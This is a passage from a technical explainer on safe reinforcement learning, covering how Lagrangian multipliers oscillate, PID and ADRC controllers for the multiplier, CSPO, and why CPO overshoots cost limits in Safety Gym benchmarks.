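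A developer with only the plain multiplier therefore has to choose between cost that swings widely and an agent that does its task less well. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which covers four tasks with five random seeds each, also reports that PPO-Lagrangian often oscillates significantly, and attributes this to the difficulty of choosing the starting value and learning rate. The plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the real extremes may have been larger than those shown.

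### Why proofs assume a slow multiplier

Theorists avoid the oscillator by assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to work by Borkar in 2005. If λ barely moves, the policy has time to become nearly the best one for the current λ before λ changes again. Cost then depends only on the current λ, and no longer on the path the parameters took. The parameters have no leftover speed to carry them past the limit. The multiplier update becomes an ordinary downhill search on the function

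$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

where L is the Lagrangian. D is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so small enough steps approach its lowest point.

A small learning rate α for the multiplier λ can prolong violations. Suppose an agent has an average episode cost of 50 under a limit of 25 and won't come down to the limit until λ reaches 1. With α = 0.0001, λ rises by 0.0025 per iteration and needs 400 iterations to reach 1, out of the 500 in OmniSafe's example run. If cost falls somewhat in the meantime, λ rises more slowly and needs even longer. Stooke and colleagues likewise note that the proofs permit many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. The assumption that λ changes slowly helps the proofs but is a poor guide when safety during training matters.

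Cost can jump even when the multiplier changes very slowly. In the invented example of the cautious and direct policies, D has a kink at λ = 0.24, where the best policy's cost jumps between 5 and 55. As λ drifts back and forth across that value, an agent that always finds the best policy alternates between costs far under and far over the limit.

### A guarantee for the average policy

Without the assumption of a slow multiplier, most theorems on primal-dual methods apply to a random mixture of the policies from training and don't cover the last policy, which is the one developers normally keep. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result. After T iterations, a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random has a return within a small error ε of the best possible and violates the constraint by at most ε. Using the mixture means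 storing every policy from training, which would be 500 networks in OmniSafe's example, and drawing one at random for each use.

In the toy model, the mixture of the first 20 policies almost meets the limit, but the last policy's cost can be anything from 12.2 to 37.8.

Averaging the networks' weights into a single policy does not solve the problem, because a network with averaged weights does not necessarily behave like the average of the policies. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ReLOAD* on a problem with only two states, and the averaged network did not converge.

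A related weakness affects guarantees about violations during training. Theorists often bound an algorithm's regret, which here means the sum of its constraint violations over all episodes. An episode below the limit usually counts as a negative violation and offsets one above it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can therefore have zero regret while being unsafe in every second episode. They argue that driving too carefully today does not make up for crashing into a wall yesterday, and they prefer strong regret, which counts only the positive violations. Over the first 20 iterations of the toy model, the usual sum is 1.9, while the sum of only the positive violations is 82.1.

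Better proofs would not remove this problem, because it comes from the plain method itself. According to Müller and colleagues, the method oscillates around the best solution and converges only on average. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also identifies oscillation as the reason individual policies do not come close to satisfying the constraints.

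Violations harm nobody when a developer trains only in simulation, so the developer can save many policies and keep the best one that meets the limit. This works in the toy model, where some policies have costs just under 25. It works less well where cost jumps between 5 and 55, because the only policy that meets the limit is the cautious one with a cost of 5.

Published averages can hide these oscillations. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied the limit but didn't move the robot forward. The runs were evidently out of step, so their highs and lows canceled out.

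Averaging over time can also hide oscillation. Spoor and colleagues trained the plain multiplier on the Point robot's level 1 Goal task with ten random seeds and a limit of 25. They report an average cost of 25.52 over the last 5% of training (1.75 million steps), with a standard deviation of 0.56 between seeds. A run that had settled at 25.5 would give this average, but so would one that completed several full swings around 25.5 in that time.

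### Getting the last policy to converge

A method has last-iterate convergence if the current policy and multiplier approach the solution, and average-iterate convergence if only their averages do. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time, each step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so they spiral outward however small the steps are. The toy model with simultaneous updates is the same game in different units.

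ReLOAD replaces each gradient with an "optimistic" one, twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the latest change and bends the path inward. In the toy model, it would shrink the swing to about 30% of its size every 20 iterations. To guarantee convergence, both the policy and the multiplier need this correction. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one is not enough for some problems.

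In the walking task, the ReLOAD agent learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it under the height limit. In Catch, a game where the agent moves a paddle under falling balls, the constraint limited how long the agent could spend on the left side of the screen. The ordinary agent alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over to catch the ball.

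The convergence proof applies to state-action frequencies, where the problem is convex, not to neural networks. Müller and colleagues add that the algorithm in the proof has no efficient implementation. Moskovitz and colleagues chose tasks and limits known to cause oscillation. They found that an older set of constrained robot tasks used extreme limits, at which one signal dominates and oscillation does not arise, so the plain method's performance depends partly on the limit.

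Another approach damps the oscillation directly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved last-iterate convergence for two methods, one optimistic and one regularized, that both update the policy and multiplier at comparable speeds. The regularized method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which supplies the missing curvature, and shrinks λ slightly at every update, so older violations gradually drop out of the running total.

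Shrinking λ also changes where cost settles. If each update in the toy model first reduces λ by 1%, the swing gets about 10% smaller every 20 iterations, and cost settles at 26 instead of 25. At 5%, the swing gets about 40% smaller over the same period, but cost settles at 30. Regularization weak enough to keep cost close to the true limit therefore makes convergence slow.

Müller and colleagues extended the approach to several constraints and to agents that have to learn how their environment works, and gave the first primal-dual method whose average strong regret per episode provably shrinks toward zero. The guaranteed rate was very slow. By Lu and colleagues' count, the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many updates. In 2026, Lu and colleagues reduced this to roughly 1/ε³·⁵, or about 11 times as many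 updates to halve the error, for a somewhat different kind of problem with no fixed episode length. Their method needs a good initial policy but doesn't assume, as many earlier proofs did, that training can start from any state. In a test with two possible actions, it converged to the solution while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. The theorems cover problems small enough to list every state, and policies built from a fixed set of features. Safety Gym's robots are controlled by neural networks, which fit neither case, so PPO-Lagrangian's last policy there still has no such guarantee.

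## PID and later controllers for the multiplier

The plain Lagrange multiplier reacts late because it depends only on the running total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues added two terms that react sooner, one based on how far cost is from the limit now and the other on how fast cost is rising. They remove most of the swings and the overshoot, but cost still ends up at the limit.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

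Engineers call this combination PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose a cruise control has to hold a car at 100 km/h:

- The proportional term depends on the current error. A car that is 10 km/h too slow gets twice as much extra throttle as one that is 5 km/h too slow.
- The integral term adds up past errors. On a long hill, a car with only proportional control would stay a little too slow, because the extra throttle disappears along with the error. The integral term keeps growing until the car is back at 100.
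- The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. It eases off the throttle while the car is gaining speed quickly, before it reaches 100.

In safe reinforcement learning, the error is the average episode cost minus the limit, and a larger λ pushes cost down. The toy model from the previous section shows why the controller needs the integral term. In that model, cost holds steady only when λ equals 1. A proportional term of 0.05(cost − 25) alone reaches 1 at a cost of 45, so cost would settle 20 above the limit.

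### The PID-Lagrangian algorithm

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm takes the average episode cost J_c and computes a new λ:

$$\Delta \leftarrow J_c - d$$

$$\partial \leftarrow \max(0,\; J_c - J_{\text{prev}})$$

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial)$$

$$J_{\text{prev}} \leftarrow J_c$$

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed numbers that set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, the controller is the same as the plain multiplier.

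The first line computes the error, which is positive when cost is above the limit. The second computes the rise in cost since the last iteration and counts a fall as zero, so the derivative term can resist an increase in cost without slowing a decrease. J_prev starts at 0, so the whole initial cost counts as a rise in the first iteration. The third line updates the running total and clips it at zero, as the plain multiplier does. The fourth adds the three terms and clips the result, and the fifth stores the cost for the next iteration.

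The policy update then gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), as in PPO-Lagrangian. This rescaling matters more here because λ can jump between iterations. Stooke and colleagues also train separate estimators for future reward and future cost, because a single estimator of the two combined, which earlier methods used, would be out of date whenever λ jumped.

Suppose K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.05, and the running total is 60. Cost has just risen from 30 to 40 under a limit of 25. Then Δ = 15, ∂ = 10 and I = 75, so λ = 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2, and cost has two thirds of the weight. If cost falls to 32 in the next iteration, then Δ = 7, ∂ = 0 and I = 82, so λ drops to 0.35 + 0.82 = 1.17. A plain multiplier with the same K_I would have risen from 0.75 to 0.82, because cost is still above the limit.

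A controller that reacts to the latest batch passes random variation in the cost estimate straight into λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and measure the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. The newest batch has a weight of only 5% in the smoothed error. Smoothing brings back an average delay of about 19 iterations, which is short compared with the roughly 3,000 iterations in their 40-million-step runs.

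OmniSafe includes the same smoothing and delay as adjustable settings. The formula in its code comments adds the three PID terms to the previous λ, while the code, like the original algorithm, sets λ equal to their sum. Anyone who implemented the formula in the comments would get a different controller, because a proportional term that accumulates over many iterations becomes an integral term.

### Where the damping comes from

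In the oscillator equation, the plain multiplier gets its friction only from the curvature of return and cost, which constrained problems often lack. The proportional term supplies friction of its own. It changes the multiplier update and the resulting equation to

$$\dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g + \beta\, \dot{g}$$

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}\big)\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0$$

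where β is the strength of the new term. The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ is the product of a vector with itself, so it cannot be negative in any direction and never takes friction away. It resists only those changes to the policy that change the cost.

An older remedy adds a penalty proportional to g² to the training objective. This produces the same friction, but it also introduces a term that depends on the curvature of the cost and may counteract that friction.

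In this picture, the derivative term multiplies the acceleration by I + γ∇g∇gᵀ, where γ is the term's strength and I is here the identity matrix. This is like putting a heavier weight on the spring, which makes the weight pick up speed more slowly. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may also be prone to instability. Their derivation assumes smooth, continuous training and a two-sided derivative, so it explains the algorithm's behavior but doesn't guarantee it.

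### The toy simulation with damping

Adding 0.05(cost − 25) to λ in the toy model, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Iteration | Cost, plain multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 37.8 | 29.8 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
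| 15 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 1.00 |

The swings halve every two iterations, and cost never falls more than 0.03 below the limit. The sum of the positive violations over the first 20 iterations falls from 82.1 to 30.2. Twelve policies exceed the limit, compared with 11 for the plain multiplier, although several of the 12 exceed it by less than 0.5.

With a proportional gain above about 0.195, the controller overcorrects each error. Cost then jumps from one side of the limit to the other, and small deviations grow.

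The derivative term matters most when training starts far below the limit. If the toy model starts with cost and λ both at zero, cost peaks at 56.3 with the plain multiplier, at 39.3 with a proportional term added, and at 37.0 with a derivative term (gain 0.05) added as well. When cost reaches 20, λ is still zero with the proportional term alone but already 0.25 with the derivative term, so the penalty takes effect before the agent exceeds the limit.

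### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and chose its gains by hand. They first tested it on the Doggo robot's level 1 Button task, with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. At all four limits, cost and return oscillated under the plain multiplier, and a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillation. They plotted individual runs, so averaging over seeds cannot have produced the smooth curves.

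Experiments on Doggo's level 2 Goal task, with a limit of 50, varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude and tested proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once the integral gain was above 0.0001. Returns stayed relatively high as long as the integral gain was below 0.1. A developer can therefore choose an integral gain from a roughly thousandfold range, whereas the plain multiplier forces a choice between large oscillations and low returns.

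To compare whole training runs, they added up the violations over all iterations:

$$C = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

Like strong regret, this sum ignores iterations below the limit. In a plot of final return against this sum, where each point is an average of four runs, proportional control reached combinations of high return and low violation that the plain multiplier did not reach at any learning rate.

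The violation sum also fell in the three other environments tested: the Point robot's level 1 Goal task (limit 25), the Car robot's level 1 Button task (limit 50) and Doggo's level 1 Button task (limit 200). The improvement held for integral gains below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

Returns held up because λ no longer jumped between extremes. In the Button task with Doggo, λ stayed fairly steady under proportional control and a moderate integral gain, so the agent could learn from reward in every iteration.

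The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task, with and without proportional control. In two further experiments, the cost limit rose after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in the Point task and from 50 to 100 in the Car task. Cost then rose toward the new limit, and the derivative term made it rise more gradually and overshoot less.

### The limit as a setpoint

In those last two experiments, the controller also could not keep the agents' cost at its earlier level. The agents had been training under a lower limit, and when the limit was raised, their cost rose too. Stooke and colleagues describe the cost limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain". In control engineering, a setpoint is the value that a controller is meant to hold, like the temperature set on a thermostat.

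This follows from the algorithm's third line. Suppose cost settles at 20 under a limit of 25. The error is then −5, so the running total falls by 5 in every iteration and λ falls with it. The agent takes more risks, and cost rises. Training can settle only when the error is zero or the running total has reached zero. In the second case, the agent usually stays under the limit with little or no weight on cost. The other two terms don't change this, because once training has settled, the derivative term has no rise in cost to resist and the proportional term has no error to correct.

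When cost is below the limit, the proportional term lowers λ, so the agent takes more risk. In the toy model, if the running total contributes 1.0 to λ, a cost of 15 gives λ = 0.5, and cost goes back up by 5 in the next iteration. Only the derivative term slows the rise toward the limit.

Damping therefore removes the very safe policies along with the very unsafe ones. In the toy model, cost no longer rises to 37.8 or falls to 12.2, and the average stays close to 25. A well-tuned controller can still have a high violation rate. If average cost equals the limit and episode costs vary symmetrically around it, about half of the episodes exceed the limit.

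With a large enough derivative gain, however, noise could make cost settle below the limit. Cost estimates fluctuate from batch to batch, and the one-sided derivative responds only to the rises, so on average it adds to λ. The running total normally shrinks to compensate, but it cannot go below zero, so it may not fully offset a large derivative term. A developer who wants cost below the limit can achieve that more predictably by giving the controller a lower limit.

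### ADRC-Lagrangian

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID still reacts too slowly and depends too much on its gains. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from the 1990s.

The first is a moving target. At the start of training, cost may be far from the limit, and a controller that tries to close the gap at once tends to overshoot. ADRC-Lagrangian instead follows a path that starts at the current cost and bends smoothly toward the limit:

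$$r(t) = d + \big(x_0 - d\big)e^{-ct} + \big(v_0 + c\,(x_0 - d)\big)\,t\,e^{-ct}$$

x₀ is the initial cost, v₀ is its initial rate of change, and c sets the speed of the path. For example, if the limit is 25, c is 0.1, and cost starts at 65 with no initial change, the target is about 54 after 10 time units, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. The method therefore allows violations early on by design. When cost starts below the limit, the same formula gives a path that rises slowly, and the controller can raise λ while the agent is still within the limit.

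The second change is an observer, a small calculation that estimates the combined effect on cost of everything except λ. In the toy model, the agent's pursuit of reward raises cost by 10 in every iteration, and λ lowers it by 10λ. An observer would subtract λ's expected effect from the actual change in cost, take the remainder as the effect of pursuing reward, and set λ to cancel it.

The observer and the controller combine algebraically into a PID controller whose proportional, integral and derivative terms are measured from the moving target. Its three gains all depend on one number, the observer gain, which the algorithm adjusts during training using the observed costs.

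Zhang and colleagues compared the three multipliers on Safety-Gymnasium tasks in OmniSafe, with a cost limit of 25, five random seeds and 4 million steps per run. The table gives the violation rate, here the share of training episodes with a cost above the limit, with the average episode cost over training in parentheses.

| Task and base algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
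| Car Push, PPO | 68.5% (43.4) | 62.4% (33.7) | 42.2% (29.2) |
| Racecar Goal, PPO | 80.9% (54.2) | 72.3% (49.0) | 47.1% (30.1) |
| Racecar Goal, TRPO | 64.3% (43.7) | 49.3% (30.9) | 34.0% (22.0) |
| Racecar Push, PPO | 57.9% (35.5) | 70.8% (49.7) | 47.3% (29.4) |
| Car Circle, PPO | 46.7% (33.5) | 52.8% (31.2) | 21.4% (18.9) |

ADRC has the lowest violation rate in every row. The paper prints two conflicting sets of Car Push results for every base algorithm except PPO, so the table includes only the PPO figures for that task. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Racecar Goal with PPO, the standard deviation was between 19 and 25 percentage points for each method, so the 8.6-point gap between PID and the plain multiplier could easily be due to chance.

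On Racecar Push and Car Circle, PID had a higher violation rate than the multiplier it was supposed to improve. The damping argument does not predict this for a well-tuned controller. Zhang and colleagues used OmniSafe's default PID gains for every task, and those gains may not suit these two.

ADRC's average cost over training was still above the limit of 25 in three of the five rows. It was clearly below 25 in the other two, although cost should converge to the limit according to the accompanying theory. Swings around 25 would not produce an average of 18.9, but a slowly rising target could, and so could the one-sided derivative, which ADRC's published algorithm also uses. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that deliberately aims for a cost below the limit. In their simplified model of training, cost eventually stays within the limit if the gap between the target and the limit is larger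 than the controller's tracking error.

Staying further below the limit usually reduced reward. In the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate over training episodes from 39.3% to 0.9% and the average cost from 24.4 to 12.0, while average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. Reward also fell with PPO on both Hopper and Swimmer, another velocity task. It rose only on Swimmer with TRPO, from 27.7 to 35.7, at a slightly lower cost.

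### How much depends on the gains

Zhang and colleagues varied PID's derivative gain on Car Push with PPO to show that PID is fragile. The violation rate over training episodes was 50.6% at a gain of 1, 66.0% at 0.1, 67.3% at the default of 0.01 and 99.8% at 0.001. On Car Button, all three gains they tried gave rates above 99%.

The jump at the low end is hard to explain by the gain alone. At 0.01, a rise of 10 in the smoothed cost adds only 0.1 to λ, and at 0.001 it adds 0.01. Removing such a small term should not more than triple the average cost, from 34.7 to 121.5, so differences between runs probably contributed. Average reward was close to zero or negative at all four settings, which suggests none of these agents learned to push the box.

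ADRC was also sensitive to its settings. On Car Push with PPO, changing its proportional setting from 0.1 to 1 raised the violation rate from 16.3% to 86.1%, compared with 67.3% for PID and 46.4% for the plain multiplier in the same experiment. Changing the speed of the path from 0.2 to 0.15 raised the rate from 12.3% to 56.7%. On Racecar Goal, however, every ADRC setting tested did better than both PID and the plain multiplier.

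They also removed the two new parts, the moving target and the self-adjusting gain, one at a time on Racecar Goal. The full method had a violation rate of 33.1%. Removing one part raised the rate to 54.1% and removing the other raised it to 65.4%, but two tables in the paper conflict on which figure belongs to which removal. Both rates are below PID's 79.3%, so each part seems to help.

Tuning is difficult partly because the right gains, like λ itself, scale with the size of the rewards. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost gradient in each iteration to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 has the same meaning in every task. When they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in the Point robot's Goal task, the three runs differed dramatically without rescaling but were nearly identical with it.

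### CSPO

*CSPO*, short for constraint-sensitive policy optimization, also uses the gradient, but to decide how hard to correct a violation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the smallest change to the policy's parameters that would bring cost back to the limit. If g is the violation and ∇g is its gradient, this change has length

$$\frac{g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}$$

A fixed proportional gain does not adjust for how steeply cost responds to the parameters. The step must be short when the response is steep, to avoid overshooting, and long when cost barely responds.

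CSPO keeps the plain multiplier but adds a correction to it whenever cost is above the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\, \max(0,\, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here α is the fraction of the violation to remove, between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is in effect a proportional term that works only above the limit and whose gain falls as the gradient gets longer. With a violation of 10 and α = 0.3, it adds 0.12 to λ when the gradient has length 5 and 0.0075 when it has length 20. The same increase in λ has more effect when the gradient is steeper, so to a first approximation the correction removes the same share of the violation in both cases.

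The correction vanishes once cost is back within the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. They present this as an advantage, since the agent gives up no reward. It also means that CSPO, like PID, does nothing to make cost settle below the limit when the constraint is binding.

The method still requires choosing α, which in the main experiments was 0.85 for the velocity tasks, where violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. On the Point robot's Goal task, larger values brought cost back to the limit faster but temporarily lowered reward. The proposed automatic rule sets α to the violation as a fraction of the limit, so a cost of 35 under a limit of 25 gives α = 0.4. The correction also relies on a good estimate of the cost gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues concede that this estimate may be noisy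 when costs are rare or change abruptly.

### Several limits at once

A robot may have to respect limits on speed, position and energy at the same time, each with its own multiplier. The controllers for these multipliers affect one another. If two constraints are nearly identical, such as two speed limits a few percent apart, both controllers respond to the same violation, and the agent receives roughly twice the intended correction. In the toy model, a proportional gain of 0.1 works well for a single constraint, but two copies of that constraint act like a gain of 0.2, which is unstable. Corrections for opposing constraints, such as a minimum and a maximum speed, can instead cancel each other.

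Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested PID multipliers under such conditions on a different benchmark, Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, a car and a drone have to follow a circle without leaving a boundary or going too fast. With both limits in force, the PPO agents with PID multipliers were unstable and failed to follow the circle reliably, so Lim and Yoo left them out of the later experiments.

The TRPO versions performed better. When Lim and Yoo added a minimum speed and gradually raised it, the TRPO agents sometimes kept a higher return than other methods but satisfied the constraints less consistently. Lim and Yoo attribute this to multipliers that grew rapidly and destabilized training. Their own method, LOCU, uses no multiplier controller. It converts the reward and constraint gradients into perpendicular directions, then solves for the best small step that satisfies all the limits together.

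### Comparing the controllers

The PID-Lagrangian controller differs in each of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. Lim and Yoo used 0.2, 0.002 and 0.1 with TRPO, and 0.15, 0.005 and 0.1 with PPO. In the CSPO experiments, PPO with PID finished the Point robot's Goal task almost exactly at the limit, but with less than a third of the plain multiplier's return, which is a poor result for PID, or at least for those gains.

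Researchers who proposed a new method also chose its settings, and they had more reason to tune it well than to tune its rivals well. Stooke and colleagues partly corrected for this by testing the plain multiplier over a wide range of learning rates, which makes their evidence for proportional control the most convincing of the group. Zhang and colleagues mostly ran the older multipliers at OmniSafe's defaults. In their tests on Car Push with PPO, the violation rate over training episodes ranged from 12.3% to 86.1% for ADRC and from 50.6% to 99.8% for PID, depending only on the settings. A badly tuned ADRC controller can therefore easily do worse than a well-tuned PID controller, and the published averages cannot show which would do better with equally careful tuning.

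## Trust-region and penalty methods at the limit

Trust-region methods compute a new correction in every update, whereas the controllers in the previous section adjust one multiplier over many iterations. Penalty methods build the limit into the objective with a coefficient that the developer usually sets in advance. Most methods of both types still target an average episode cost exactly at the limit, and errors in their cost estimates determine whether they finish above or below it.

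### The CPO update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO as an extension of TRPO. In each update, TRPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return inside a trust region, which is the set of policies that behave much like the current one. CPO adds a condition on predicted cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c\big] \le d, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

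π_k is the current policy, A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, and γ is the discount factor. D_KL is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ is the size of the trust region. The left side of the cost condition is a prediction of the new policy's cost, based on data collected with the old policy.

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly. CPO therefore treats return and cost as straight lines near the current policy, and the divergence as a quadratic:

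$$\max_{x}\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

The vector x is the change in the parameters, g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and H is the curvature of the divergence. If the best step for reward stays within the limit, CPO takes it. Otherwise, CPO chooses a step whose predicted cost is exactly d.

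When the current policy is already over the limit, the trust region may not reach far enough to bring it back. The largest reduction in predicted cost that fits inside it is

$$\sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$$

If the cost exceeds the limit by more than one update can remove, no feasible update exists, and CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible without regard to reward. Suppose one update can reduce cost by at most 8 and the limit is 25. A recovery step first brings a policy with a cost of 40 down to 32. One update can remove the remaining violation of 7, so the next update optimizes reward again while bringing the cost down to 25.

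### The worst-case bound

Even with exact advantages and an exact solution to the first of the two problems above, the new policy can exceed the limit, because it visits different states from the old one. Achiam and his co-authors prove a bound on the excess:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number ε_c is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. But the discounted sum of an indicator cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out in this case.

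*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis and derives bounds with the same weakness. The bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region also shrinks, and they omit the error from estimating costs and advantages on a limited number of episodes.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that, in theory, guarantees the policy stays within the limit. It raises the predicted cost by a safety allowance that grows with the new policy's distance from the current one. With a discount factor close to 1, this allowance is so large that each update can change the policy very little, so CPO replaces the allowance with the trust region and gives up the strict guarantee.

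### Why noisy estimates push cost over the limit

In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, a batch for the Point or Car robot contained 30 episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 30 (a made-up figure), the batch average would typically differ from the true average by about 5.5. With a cost limit of 25, an update meant to bring the cost to the limit would bring it to 30 if the estimate were 5 too low, and to 20 if it were 5 too high. Such errors put the cost over the limit about half the time but leave its average at 25.

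Errors in the cost gradient do more harm because they mostly leave the real cost higher than predicted. CPO lowers predicted cost by moving against the estimated gradient, which includes noise, and movement against the noise lowers only the prediction. Suppose a network has two parameters, a true cost gradient of (3, 0) and a noisy estimate of (3, 4). A step of −0.2 times the estimate is (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers predicted cost by 5 but real cost by only 1.8, so a policy that starts at a cost of 30 and aims for 25 ends at 28.2. Real networks have thousands of parameters, so the noise has many more directions.

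CPO checks each step with a line search, which shortens the step if it violates the estimated constraints. The check relies on the same batch of data used to compute the step, so it tends to repeat any error in the estimates.

The shortfall can keep cost above the limit permanently. Suppose that the pursuit of reward adds 5 to cost in every update, and that each correction achieves only 36% of its predicted effect, as in the example. Cost then settles at about 33.9. In each update, reward pushes it up to 38.9, and CPO's correction, which is meant to remove the 13.9 above the limit of 25, removes only 5.

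PPO-Lagrangian would not settle above the limit, because its running total of violations would keep growing. CPO lacks this integral term because it calculates its multiplier from scratch in each update, so earlier violations do not increase the multiplier.

Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors and recommended a safety factor, which they called cost shaping. In most of their experiments, they added to each step's cost the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, as predicted by a learned model. When this inflated cost is at the limit, the true cost is below the limit. They tested CPO on tasks where robots run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO drove cost "almost directly to the limit", but this was the inflated cost in every environment except Point-Gather. Without shaping, CPO still came close to satisfying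 the true constraint.

### CPO's failure in Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three random seeds each. They report scores relative to unconstrained PPO, and a normalized violation of 0 means cost was within the limit of 25.

| Algorithm | Normalized violation | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 |
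| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 |

In an environment where PPO's average episode cost was 65, a violation of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 49. CPO's agents collected their higher return while breaking the limit, so that return doesn't show that CPO learned better. CPO's violation was 0.353 with the Point robot, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo, the last slightly worse than PPO's.

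Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's violations on approximation errors and inferred that these environments were harder than the ones in the 2017 tests. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TRPO-Lagrangian also limits its steps with a trust region and learns from noisy batches, yet it had almost no violation. Unlike CPO, it has a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. This difference fits the argument above, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

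The comparison also left out the learned predictor that CPO had used for cost shaping, and with it the safety factor. Ray and colleagues tuned all the algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not show any of them at its best. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so hostility to CPO is an unlikely explanation. In his 2021 thesis, he writes that Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits and led him to turn to PID multipliers.

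Later implementations mostly confirm the failure, but not on every task. In the paper that introduced P3O, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO finished with a cost of 57.7 under a limit of 50 on a circle task, and 0.73 under a limit of 0.5 on a gathering task. (This is a different group from the one behind ADRC-Lagrangian.)

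Dai and colleagues tested CPO on eight tasks. On the four from Safety Gym, all with a limit of 25, its average cost was between 52.2 and 154.6. On the other four, which involved running or moving in a circle, it finished within the limit. With a humanoid robot, for example, its cost was 19.7 under a limit of 20.14. Safety Gym's random layouts make costs vary more between episodes, so this pattern fits the noise explanation. However, the averages are uncertain. On the Point robot's Goal task, for example, CPO's cost was 89.4, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 65.4.

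Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, also attribute CPO's overshoot to noisy cost advantages. A second cause, they say, is that the cost condition affects the update only near the limit, so until then the agent pursues reward with nothing to slow its approach.

### Returning by projection: PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP

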